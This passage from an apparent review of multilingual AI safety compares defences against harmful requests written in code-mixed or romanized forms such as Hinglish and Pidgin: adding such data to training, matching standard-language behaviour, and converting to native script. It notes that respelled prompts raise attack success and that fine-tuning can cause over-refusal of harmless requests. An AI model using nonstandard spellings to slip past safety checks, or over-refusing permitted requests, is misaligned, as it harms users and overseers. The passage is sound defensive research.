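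These headline statements give no figures by language or script, so they provide no evidence about Hinglish or Arabizi. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluates seven models and covers 18 languages, but as with guard models, the number of languages doesn't show which written forms are included. Reporting each form in a separate row would show this.

### Three ways to close the gap

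Developers can add every written form to the training data, train a model to treat unusual forms like their standard equivalents, or convert messages to a standard form before they reach the model. None of these studies compared all three on the same model and requests.

#### Add every form

The best evidence for adding mixed forms to training data comes from guard models, such as BanglaShield, a small classifier that learned to handle romanized Bangla. The Singlish and African results show that chat models can also learn from such data.

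The main danger is over-refusal, which Li and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on altered spellings. The Singlish results suggest that developers can prevent much of it by including as much harmless text as harmful text in each form. They would also have to keep adding data, because new slang and language pairs keep appearing.

#### Match the standard version

Aswal and Jaiswal trained Llama 3 to respond to respelled Hinglish as it responds to English, which more than halved attack success. The method could also use pairs of harmless prompts, so that the model learns to help whenever it would help in English. It suits a model that already behaves well in the standard form and can read the nonstandard one.

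But the model will copy whatever it does in English, including its mistakes. If an insult to a Nigerian ethnic group no longer seems insulting in translation, the model will learn to overlook it in Pidgin. The evidence also comes from only one model and one form of writing.

Gupta and colleagues describe a related method that brings the internal representations of code-mixed sentences closer to those of their single-language versions. It was designed for tasks such as comparing meanings, and matching activations alone did little to improve safety in the Hinglish experiment.

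#### Convert first

Converting messages to native script requires no retraining, so a company can do it with a model it doesn't control. The best evidence for this approach is the health-message study by Khullar and colleagues, in which conversion recovered most of the accuracy lost on romanized text.

The choice of standard form is not obvious. Gupta and colleagues recommend the opposite conversion, from native script to Latin letters, to reduce token fragmentation. Their recommendation comes from work on labelling and classification, not safety, and the January study found no clear advantage for either script. A developer would therefore have to test both directions for each model and language.

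Conversion also adds cost and delay, and it can get a message's meaning wrong or soften it without the user knowing. As with look-alike letters, a service can limit the damage from these errors by giving the converted copy only to the guard model.
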